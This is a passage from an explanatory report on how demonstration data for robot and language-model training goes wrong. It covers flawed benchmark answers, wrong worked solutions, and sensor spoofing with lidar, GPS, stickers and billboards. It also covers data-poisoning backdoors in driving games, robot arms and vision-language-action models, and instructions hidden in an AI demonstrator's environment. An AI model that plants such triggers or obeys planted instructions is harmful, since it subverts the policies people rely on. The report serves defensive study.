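The processing cut jerk by about 81%, but almost one in seven of the final recordings no longer completed the task. Zhao and colleagues do not explain these failures. The smoothing may have caused some of them, because it fits a curve through 15 neighbouring samples. At five samples a second, these span 2.8 seconds, which is long enough to alter the small movements just before a grasp. In a separate test on 16 tasks, processing shifted the robot's position by 4 cm on average, and by 25 cm in one task.

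Additional training on the processed data still raised the success rate of π0.5 from 83.9% to 88.8% on a test with changed cameras, lighting and layouts. However, Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy on the raw recordings for comparison, so the result does not show whether the smoothing helped. A developer who wants smoother data could replay each processed recording and use the raw version whenever the replay fails.

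## How do written demonstrations for language models go wrong?

Developers also train language models on human demonstrations. A contractor writes an example answer, a student writes out the solution to a maths problem, or an office worker records the clicks and keystrokes of a computer task, and the model learns to reproduce them. GSM8K is a well-known collection of school maths problems with written solutions. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), GSM8K's makers first hired freelancers through the website Upwork and then used Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

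Engineers call this training supervised fine-tuning, and it is behaviour cloning applied to text. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as the same logarithmic penalty, summed over the tokens of the answer, so it also treats everything in the demonstration as correct.

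Errors spread differently in text, however. A writer who miscalculates in the third line of a solution usually carries the wrong number through the lines below, so the final answer can be wrong even though every other step follows correctly from the one before it.

### Slips, mistakes and copying faults

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks, including the reference answers used to grade models. One question concerns the angles at which two observers see four stars. The writer of the reference answer had the right algebraic expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step and gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. The question asks for a ratio of two quantities that are never negative, so a quick check of the sign would have caught the error.

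Another reference answer looks more like a mistake. The question is whether a weakly damped particle on a spring can ever get back to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one, and the reference answer is no. In fact, a weakly damped particle can get there sooner, though it then overshoots. The writer seems to have misapplied the familiar rule that critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting.

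Written answers can also become outdated. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, cites an exam question about the number of NATO members whose reference answer is 15. That was correct until 1982, but NATO now has 32. Translation can make an answer wrong too. One maths problem asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The reference answer is 130, based on the 26 letters of English, but Arabic has 28 letters, so the answer in Arabic should be 140.

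Copying and formatting faults are the written counterpart of recording faults. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that several Arabic benchmarks had empty answer fields and answer keys that pointed to nonexistent options.

### How often are reference answers wrong?

The physicists found flaws in all six benchmarks. Experts wrote new questions for the first three benchmarks in the table, while the other three consist mostly of existing exercises and exam questions.

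| Benchmark | Questions covered | Questions checked | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | All | 30 (60%) |
| CritPt | 56 | All | 21 (38%) |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 that an AI model failed | 86 (43%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 that the model failed | 26 (26%) |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 that the model failed | 18 (18%) |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 that the model failed | 13 (13%) |

The audit counts ambiguous questions and incorrect answers as the same kind of flaw, so these are not rates of wrong answers. All 21 flaws in CritPt must be in the questions, since the physicists had no access to its official answers. The last four rows probably miss some flaws, because nobody checked the questions that the model had apparently answered correctly. The flaws were also hard to judge. Two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions they both examined, and a third review settled each dispute.

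*Jais 3* audited 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The rate ranged from 0.6% in a small set on Arab culture to 18.2% in a medical one. Three AI models reviewed every question that at least one other strong model had answered incorrectly, and the team removed a question only if all three found a serious problem. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the reviewing models judged the reference answer incorrect, which suggests that roughly 2.6% of all the answers were wrong. People checked only a random sample of the removals, so errors that the three models share could have affected the result. Only some of the questions came from experts, and others came from school exams and translations.

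Other audits found rates closer to the Arabic figure. Experts re-examined 462 questions that automatic checks had flagged in a test of Islamic scholarship (*IslamicTurathBench*, 2026). They corrected 112, or 3.2% of the whole test, and revised the reference answer in 78 of those. *KisMATH* (2025) investigated cases where an AI model disagreed with the reference, and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions in 1,000 test problems from GSM8K.

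The error rate is about 1% in school arithmetic, while a third or more of research-level physics questions have flaws. This fits people's tendency to make more errors on hard cases, although the audits used different methods and definitions of a flaw.

Review by a second person doesn't remove every error. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated by hand into a language that a computer can check. After people had reviewed the translations, AI models still found mistakes in 11 of them.

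### Errors in training sets

All the figures so far except the last come from test answers, so they are only indirect evidence about training data. Training data may contain more errors than tests because developers check it less carefully, or fewer because test writers look for unusually hard questions. Tests and training data can also overlap, because developers use reference answers to decide which of a model's attempts to reward during training. Ansari and colleagues warn that such training on flawed questions could reinforce incorrect behaviour, and advise developers to expect some errors.

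Direct audits of training sets are harder to find. The best-studied area is probably database queries, where a person reads a question in plain language and writes code to retrieve the answer. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) cites audits of test and training sets that found errors in up to 52% of items. That figure is for the BIRD test set and includes faulty questions and background notes. A corrected version of BIRD that fixes only the queries changes 16.1% of them. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate manual check of BIRD that led to 412 corrections. The largest group needed changes only to the query, most often because its logic did not match the question.

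BIRD's training set has had much less scrutiny. Researchers have described kinds of error in it, such as queries that ignore ties when they sort results, but nobody has published a large-scale correction.

An audit of a maths training set was more reassuring. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that an AI audit of 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning removed 4,471 (11.7%), mostly for faults such as ambiguous wording or missing figures. Only 154 (0.4% of the set) had a wrong or missing answer as their main fault. However, a single AI model did the checking, and a correct final answer does not guarantee that the steps of a worked solution are right.

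### Machine text sold as human work

A person paid to write an answer can have a language model write it and submit the result as their own. Robot recordings have no close equivalent of this fault.

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that the translators of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in many languages, probably used machine translation at least some of the time. Belebele's makers wrote that they had used none, "relying solely on experts fluent in English and the target language". But in one Icelandic question, where the answer options are countries and other political entities, the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that nobody fluent in both languages would make this mistake.

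Three of the researchers also rated a sample of 90 from Belebele's 900 Icelandic questions and found surprisingly few free of errors. They found no severely flawed questions in a sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted, and no valid ones in a sample of 250 from HellaSwag-IS, an uncorrected machine translation. The raters agreed only moderately on Belebele, and poor translation does not prove that a machine did it, so the turkey is the best evidence of machine translation. It doesn't show how much of the test was machine-translated or how often contractors sell machine-written text as training data, and better translation software would not have left this clue.

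When people secretly use a chatbot to answer, their independent errors can become systematic ones. Suppose a buyer asks three people the same yes-or-no question and keeps the majority answer. If each person is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three copy the answer from the same chatbot, which is also wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look reliable.

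The buyer also loses the expert knowledge they paid for. But machine-written solutions can work better than human ones for teaching a model to reason through a problem, even when they reach the wrong answer.

### What wrong solutions teach a model

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged worked solutions in several ways to see which kind of damage mattered. An AI model had written the solutions, which were long and included checks, false starts and changes of approach. For each kind of damage, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model, on about 4,600 solutions and tested it on four sets of maths problems.

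| Solutions used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

(The paper gives the average without training as 56.7% in one place, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.)

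Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters far more than its content. Training on solutions with wrong answers still produced about 73% of the improvement that correct ones did, while shuffling the steps removed most of the improvement. The 73% is imprecise because most of the gap between correct and wrong solutions comes from a test of only 30 problems, of which the model trained on correct solutions solved 12 and the model trained on wrong ones solved 9.

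The results for digits are consistent with the model learning the most common answer. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), compared with 7% for each wrong digit. If all are replaced, every digit, including the right one, appears 10% of the time. The experiment tested only random errors, and systematic ones could do more harm at a much lower rate.

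*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) confirms the result for wrong answers. The researchers had a model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, then trained several models on one set or the other. On maths tests, models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models. On general knowledge, science and coding, the two groups differed by about one percentage point on average.

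One of the models solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those problems, so the models did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues argue that the solutions mainly teach a model to organise knowledge it already has, by breaking a problem into parts and working through them in order.

Wrong solutions can also be worth keeping because of the problems they cover. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that filtering 1,000 solutions by their final answer left 421 and removed mostly long attempts at difficult problems.

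Machines wrote the solutions in all three of these studies. Chandra and colleagues trained small models on three kinds of solution, including human-written ones.

| Model and test | Human, correct | Machine, wrong answer | Machine, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, competition maths | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, competition maths | 30% | 32% | 34% |

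Models trained on machine-written solutions scored higher than those trained on human-written ones, even when the machine-written answers were wrong. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because the machine-written solutions are worded more like what the trained model would write itself, which makes them easier to learn from. When another model rephrased the human solutions without changing their content, the larger model's score rose from 30% to 37%, the highest score from any training set.

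The other part of their explanation is that a wrong final answer often comes from a mostly correct solution. They read ten solutions with wrong answers by one model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted some combinations of school courses more than once and still reached the correct total, 9.

Training on solutions that are wrong throughout can make a model less accurate. Chandra and colleagues had one model write solutions full of invented formulas and false theorems, then trained a small model on mixtures of these and solutions with correct answers. As the flawed share rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the small model's accuracy on competition maths fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. It had scored 12% before any of this training. Correct answers also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which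 the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The same model scored 36% on it after training on correct machine-written solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

Checking only final answers can miss another kind of damage. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on solutions in which 10% of the tokens in certain sentences were out of order. Their answers remained almost as accurate as before, but none of the solutions they wrote passed a check of the steps. Heavier shuffling reduced accuracy too. Invalid steps matter if people rely on them to understand or check the model's work.

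Wrong content seems more harmful in advice. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in finance, health, law and coding, with 10% to 90% of the examples correct. Models trained on mostly wrong examples gave much worse answers. Outside coding, some also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The wrong examples were chosen deliberately, so the experiment is closer to data poisoning than to honest error.

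The study is weak evidence about the effect of small amounts of error. Its abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance with 10% to 25% wrong data, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant. The study also has no model trained entirely on correct examples. The model it labels "100% correct" is GPT-4o without the extra training, so the training itself could have caused some of the apparent harm. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a company that sells training data.

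It is still plausible that errors do less harm in maths demonstrations than in advice. A wrong number may be one token among thousands in a long solution, and the model can learn the method from the rest. If a two-sentence answer about a medicine gives the wrong dose, the model has little else to learn from it.

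## Can interference with sensors corrupt a recording?

Someone can corrupt a demonstration without access to the file by interfering with what the sensors receive while another person does the task. The equipment then stores a misleading record even though it is working normally. Nearly all the research on such interference concerns vehicles, and most of it tests attacks on already trained models.

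### Two ways to mislead a sensor

One way to corrupt a recording is to change the scene, which the sensor then records accurately. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) gives many examples. Researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Others placed 3D-printed objects that detection models mistook for vehicles, or stuck patches on signs. The patches reflect headlights at night but are hard to notice by day.

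The other way is to send the sensor a false signal. A lidar, which maps its surroundings in 3D, fires laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after t seconds, the object is at a distance of

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two allows for the journey there and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that something is 30 metres away. A false pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 15 metres, where there may be nothing. Stronger laser pulses can also overwrite the genuine echoes from an object, so that it disappears from the scan.

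Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. GPS signals lack authentication, so a receiver can lock on to stronger counterfeit signals and calculate the wrong position, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on robotic vehicles by Xu, Han and colleagues (2022). *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), reports that false GPS signals drew a yacht off its planned route in 2013.

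A driver can usually see a change to the scene and may respond to it. If someone puts up a fake stop sign and the driver stops, the file correctly shows a driver stopping at a stop sign. But drivers can't see a lidar's infrared pulses or sense a false GPS signal, so when someone fakes either one, the file pairs false sensor data with the driver's response to the real road.

### What researchers have achieved on real hardware

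Lidar attacks have recently become much more practical. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from the roadside at a car approaching at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. They removed objects from its lidar scan with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was within its braking distance of about 20 metres. Targets in earlier studies moved at 5 km/h at most. Some newer lidars mark their pulses to reject foreign ones, but an adapted version of the attack still removed over 96% of the points in the targeted part of the scan on all three commercial lidars tested. The attack assumes a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

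False readings do not always change what a vehicle does. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that did not exist. The software did not recognise any of the patterns of false points they took from earlier work as an obstacle. When they designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detection model, the success rate rose to about 75%. They tested the lidar in a laboratory and the effect on driving in a simulator.

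Another survey, *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 121 papers and found further limits. Attackers often cannot control the error precisely, and a false object may have to appear close to the vehicle over many successive frames before it causes hard braking. Vehicles also combine several sensors, so an object missing from the lidar scan may still be visible to the camera. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine sensors.

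Some of these limits matter less for a recording. A file of raw lidar data keeps the false points even if no software would mistake them for a car and nobody brakes. Zhang and colleagues describe the precision of GPS attacks as often limited to a few metres, but an error of that size is enough to put a car in the wrong lane on a map. The file would then pair a driver's correct steering with a position in oncoming traffic.

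Neither survey covers end-to-end driving systems, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving commands. These are the driving systems most like a policy trained by behaviour cloning, so the surveys are only a rough guide to how such a policy would respond to sensor interference.

### Interference before and after training

Gupta and Passerone distinguish between attacks on a model's training data, on the model itself, and on the input it receives in use. Most sensor attacks target the input in use, though descriptions of them can make this unclear. For example, Deng and colleagues describe spoofing as injecting false signals "during sensors data collection phase", by which they mean a vehicle's live sensing, not the collection of training data.

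Let s be the real situation and s′ the false version that the sensors register. In an attack on a trained policy π, the policy receives s′ and outputs π(s′), which may be wrong for s. The attack doesn't change the policy, so it works normally again once the interference stops. In an attack during data collection, a person responds to s with the right action, a, but the file stores the pair (s′, a). Training on that pair can build the error into the policy, where it remains after the attack ends.

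Suppose a driver sees a van stopped ahead and brakes, but someone has removed the van from the lidar scan. The file then pairs braking with an empty road. Now suppose a policy that uses only lidar is trained on 60 such rows and 9,940 unaltered rows in which drivers on an empty road did not brake. If the policy averages actions, it learns to brake on an empty road at 0.6% of the usual strength. If it picks the most common action, it does not brake at all. Only a policy that samples its actions has a noticeable problem, because at ten decisions a second it would brake for no reason about once every 17 seconds.

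Suppose the attacker makes the sensors record a van that isn't there. The driver sees a clear road and keeps going, so the file pairs a van ahead with not braking. Accurate records of stopped vans are much rarer than records of empty road. If the dataset has 40 accurate rows showing a stopped van, the same 60 false rows outnumber them. A policy that picks the most common action would then drive into a real van, and one that averages the recorded actions would brake at 40% of the usual strength.

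A camera could prevent much of this harm. In the false rows, the lidar shows a van but the camera shows a clear road, while in the genuine rows both show the van. A policy that uses both sensors can learn to brake only when both show a van. It might then fail to brake for a real van that the camera misses in darkness or glare.

### What altered road signs showed

The usual citation for deliberate interference is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a trained image classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so in all the images they took from 15 combinations of distance and angle. They also filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. On a second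 classifier, the attack succeeded in 80% of the still images and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

The classifiers did not control a car, and the researchers had full access to the first one when they designed the stickers for it. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less exact cropping, the average success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

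Results on commercial cars were much weaker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three methods of hiding signs from four recent car models, without access to the cars' software. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car had any effect. Eykholt and colleagues' method worked in one of its ten combinations, though it succeeded in all three runs of that one.

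One likely reason is that three of the four car models keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Seeing the sign for one second was enough for a car to remember it for at least a minute after the researchers hid it. An attack must therefore hide the sign at every moment of the approach. If an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 independent moments, it will hide the sign for the whole approach only 36% of the time. A recording lacks this protection because each affected row enters the dataset separately.

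Eykholt and colleagues did not alter any training data, so their experiment does not show that stickers can corrupt a recording. A person who drove up to their sign while recording a demonstration would probably recognise it and stop. The file would then correctly pair a stop sign covered in stickers with stopping. Training on such images might make a policy harder to fool, and Zhang and colleagues list training on altered examples among the defences. The stickers would corrupt the recording if software stored its own interpretation instead of the image, because the file would then pair "speed limit 45" with a driver who stopped.

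### Billboards beside traffic lights

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing interference during the collection of demonstrations. The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, to train a neural network that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The network was 99.57% accurate in the town where it was first trained, but only 65.51% accurate in a second town with 37 sets of lights. That drop would give a developer good reason to collect new images in the second town and retrain the network.

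The attacker in their scenario controls electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights in the second town. While the car collects images, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The scenario assumes that honest people label every image with the light's real colour, though in the simulation the labels came from the recorded state of the light. After training, the attacker switches the animals, showing a cat with green, a fish with red and a dog with yellow.

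At the affected lights, the picture predicts the colour as reliably as the light does. The training penalty depends only on whether the network gives the right label, so using the picture adds no penalty. A billboard may also be easier to recognise than a small, distant light.

After retraining on images without the attack, the network was 98.25% accurate on test images that included billboards. Billboards therefore did little harm unless the network had learned to associate their pictures with colours. The table shows its accuracy after it had learned those associations and the attacker had switched the pictures.

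| Lights with billboards during training | 3 of 37 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with billboards at the same lights | 77% | 69% | 64% | 62% | 33.89% |
| Accuracy with billboards at different lights | 85% | 75% | 73% | 63% | – |

The network also used the pictures at lights that had no billboard during training (second row of results). Moving the billboards by a few metres or using other pictures made little difference. Retraining only the last part of the network weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 18 affected lights, accuracy was still only 73.7%.

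With all 37 lights affected, accuracy was close to one third, which is what guessing would achieve if the three colours were equally common. But a network that relied entirely on the pictures would have been wrong every time, because each picture now appeared with a different colour. So the network was probably still using the lights in some images.

In this experiment, the billboards were really there, the camera recorded them accurately and the labels were correct. The attacker had only arranged for the pictures and colours to coincide. Someone who checked each image against its label would have found no errors, but someone who looked at many images from the same junction might have noticed the pattern.

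The experiment trained a classifier, not a driving policy. A policy trained by behaviour cloning could make a similar mistake, such as learning to stop for a cat, because it also learns from whatever predicts the recorded action. But it would have other cues, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and nobody knows how much they would help. Three lights were 8% of the lights in the only town used for retraining, but they would be a far smaller share of a dataset from many cities.

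### The lack of real-world evidence

Later studies have tested parts of such an attack, but none appears to have physically interfered with sensors during human demonstrations and then trained a policy on the recordings.

Several studies use real objects as triggers, the signals that activate a backdoor. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes earlier work in which sunglasses and bandanas were effective triggers, but the attacker had also mislabelled the training images. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) studied physical triggers with correctly labelled images in face and animal recognition. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used a particular pattern of movement by nearby cars as the trigger to make a simulated driving agent behave unsafely.

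*Malice in Agentland* (2025) interfered during data collection by hiding instructions in the environment where an AI model was recording demonstrations for a smaller model. However, the demonstrator was not a person, and the instructions changed its actions as well as what it observed.

The lidar experiments by Sato and colleagues came close to producing a corrupted human demonstration on real hardware. According to the team's project page, a licensed driver drove the experimental vehicle on a private road. A recording from such a test could pair a person's correct driving with a false lidar scan. However, the experiments were meant to test the attack on a vehicle in use, not to train a policy on the recordings. The claim that this kind of interference can corrupt a policy is therefore an inference from separate results.

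### How difficult would an attack be?

An attacker with a laser must be at the roadside when a data-collection car passes, and must repeat the interference many times. At ten rows a second, 1,000 hours of driving produce 36 million rows. Interfering for ten seconds affects 100 of them, or 0.0003%, so corrupting 1% of the dataset would take 3,600 such passes.

The attacker may not need 1%, because a few false records can form a majority in a rare situation. Changing the scene also takes less effort than producing false signals, because a sticker or an object stays in place after the attacker leaves. Patel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy advertising space, and point out that billboards often stand near junctions. A single billboard would affect every data-collecting car that passed it. But to exploit the result, the attacker would still need to control what appears beside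 the lights when the trained car is in use.

Redundant sensors are a stronger obstacle to false signals. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a way to detect false positions by comparing GPS with a car's other sensors. The method sets its limits from the largest normal disagreement between them, so a false position within those limits could escape notice. A developer can make the same comparison on a stored recording, and has more time to do it than a moving car does. Attackers can partly overcome this check. Zhang and colleagues describe physical objects that mislead cameras and lidar at once, and a GPS attack timed for when the vehicle gives GPS more weight than its other sensors. Comparing sensors doesn't help against a billboard, because every sensor correctly detects it.

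An attacker with access to the data has easier options than interfering with sensors. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how someone inside the collection system could add a trigger to examples as they arrive, and *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) assumes an attacker with full access to the dataset. Physical interference therefore makes most sense for an outsider, and outsiders can reach a public road far more easily than a robotics laboratory. Inside a laboratory, anyone close enough to interfere with a camera could probably record a bad demonstration themselves.

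## How much poisoned data does it take to change what a policy does?

Someone who can contribute recordings or edit the files can corrupt the data without interfering with a sensor. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of outsiders misusing a system that learned from people. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it posted racist and abusive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

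Microsoft's chatbot Tay is poor evidence about poisoned training data, though it shows that strangers with no access to a company's computers can change what a system produces if it takes in what they send. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reported that users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, though Tay composed others itself. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability but did not disclose what it was, so outsiders cannot tell how many messages the attack took or whether it changed the underlying model. The abuse was also obvious within a day, whereas someone who poisons a dataset usually wants the damage to stay hidden.

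### Aims and access

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what the trained system does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classified poisoning and other attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. According to an OECD summary, their classification sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage, what the attacker can reach, and how much the attacker knows about the learning process. For a policy trained on demonstrations, this gives roughly three aims.

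| Aim | What the attacker must change in the data | What the attacker must do after training | Would an ordinary test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failure: the policy performs badly everywhere | A large share of the records, or fewer records with extreme values | Nothing | Usually |
| Failure on chosen inputs, such as one junction | Many of the records of that situation | Nothing, if the situation arises anyway | Only if the test includes that situation |
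| Backdoor: the policy misbehaves when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present | Some records that contain the trigger | Put the trigger where the policy's sensors will detect it | Only if the test includes the trigger |

Attackers also differ in how much they control. Some can only contribute their own recordings, others can edit everyone's, and a few have a copy of the model or run the training themselves. Much of the research assumes one of the more powerful attackers, so its success rates are hard to apply to one who can only contribute recordings.

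### A red square in a driving game

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues measured how little poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. Their policies played a simple driving game. At each step, the policy received a 96-by-96-pixel image of the car and track and chose to accelerate ("gas"), brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

The researchers painted a 3-by-3-pixel red square in the top left corner of some of the frames in which the demonstrator had chosen gas. They left every action unchanged. This is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the observation but the demonstrator's action remains correct.

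They marked 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of the dataset. When they showed the trained policy images with the square, it chose gas 96.45% of the time, compared with 30.80% for a policy trained on unmarked data. Without the square, the poisoned policy drove almost as well, averaging 838.99 points to the clean policy's 841.28. The difference of 2.3 points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

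Like the billboards in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the square predicts the recorded action perfectly. The road predicts it less reliably, because a driver on a straight might accelerate or coast. The policy can therefore lower its training penalty by relying on the square.

An ordinary performance test runs the policy without the square, so it measures only the behaviour that the poisoning left intact, however many laps the policy drives. The score stayed roughly stable until the researchers had marked 70–80% of the gas frames, and it collapsed when they marked all of them. They suggest that such heavy poisoning made training unstable. A simpler explanation is that the training data no longer contained any examples of pressing the gas without the square, so the policy did not press it in normal driving. An attacker who marks too many frames would therefore be easier to catch than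 one who marks a few.

The damage also depends on when the trigger appears. The researchers limited themselves to 100 triggers per drive and placed them either at random or at critical moments. They defined a critical moment as one when the policy assigned a probability above 99.9% to an action other than gas. They repeated the test with a less conspicuous trigger, a small patch of visual noise.

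| Mark | Score with no triggers | 100 at random moments | 100 at critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 832.74 | 794.96 | −4,731.69 |
| Patch of noise | 858.38 | 841.96 | 577.43 |

Accelerating on a straight does little harm, and the policy would often have done it anyway, because gas made up about 46% of the recorded actions. Accelerating in a sharp bend, where only a turn will do, takes the car off the track, and errors then compound. (The paper's conclusion describes the critical moments as ones of high uncertainty, but its method selects the opposite.)

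The figure of −4,731.69 is an average over 100 drives. Results varied greatly across the drives, and the standard error is about 1,179. The attacker had to read the policy's action probabilities during the drive and edit its camera image to achieve this result. Someone standing beside a road has far less access, but could still guess that a bend is a good place for a trigger.

The demonstrations in this experiment came from a software agent that had learned the game by trial and error, not from human drivers, and the policy was a small network. Human drivers are less consistent, which might lead the policy to depend even more on a perfectly reliable mark, but we can't confirm that from this experiment.

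### Robot arms

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested a backdoor on two commercial robot arms, using demonstrations recorded by teleoperation. They altered five recordings, which made up 10% of the data. In each one, they added a trigger away from the work, using objects common in industrial workspaces, and changed part of the movement so that the task went wrong, for example by having the arm drop a screw while lifting it. Dropping a screw doesn't exceed the speed or force limits that a robot's controller normally enforces.

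| Task | Arm | Completed the task, no trigger | Carried out the attack, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screws by colour | FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Collecting parts | FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack worked in 36 of 40 trials. The policy's scores without the trigger were high, but the study gives no results for a policy trained on clean data alone, so it is unclear whether the poisoning lowered them. The five poisoned recordings were very few in number but a large share of the dataset, at 10%. Because the study used only one dataset size, it is unclear whether the number or the share mattered.

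Other attacks target vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 15 backdoor attacks on robot control, including several on such models. When the trigger appears, one attack opens the gripper, and others start a long sequence of movements that the attacker chose in advance. The triggers include objects in the scene, values in the robot's state readings, and text. Only two of the 15 entries mention a physical robot arm. One of those is from *AttackVLA* (2025), which replaced the actions in a small fraction of the demonstrations and combined a visual trigger with a written one.

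Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something specific. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on four vision-language-action models in simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attacks were meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when a certain object appeared and put that object on a plate instead. Two earlier attacks that relied on poisoned demonstrations achieved this in only 13.0% and 15.5% of attempts on average. But they made the robot fail at its proper task about 80% and 78% of the time, compared with 13% for unpoisoned models shown the same object. In the two cases the team examined stage by stage, the robot nearly always moved towards the object and then failed at a later step, such as releasing it or placing it stably.

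These two attacks were also less well hidden than the red square. Without the trigger, the poisoned models succeeded about nine percentage points less often than clean ones, although the figures for clean models came from other publications, which may have used different test conditions.

The team's own attack reached the target in 78.2% of attempts and lowered performance in normal use by only 3.8 points. But it assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model, uses it to design the trigger, and controls the training. On a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its own task in 72. These figures are a better guide to what could be done by a dishonest supplier of finished policies than by a dishonest contributor of recordings.

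### A few hundred documents

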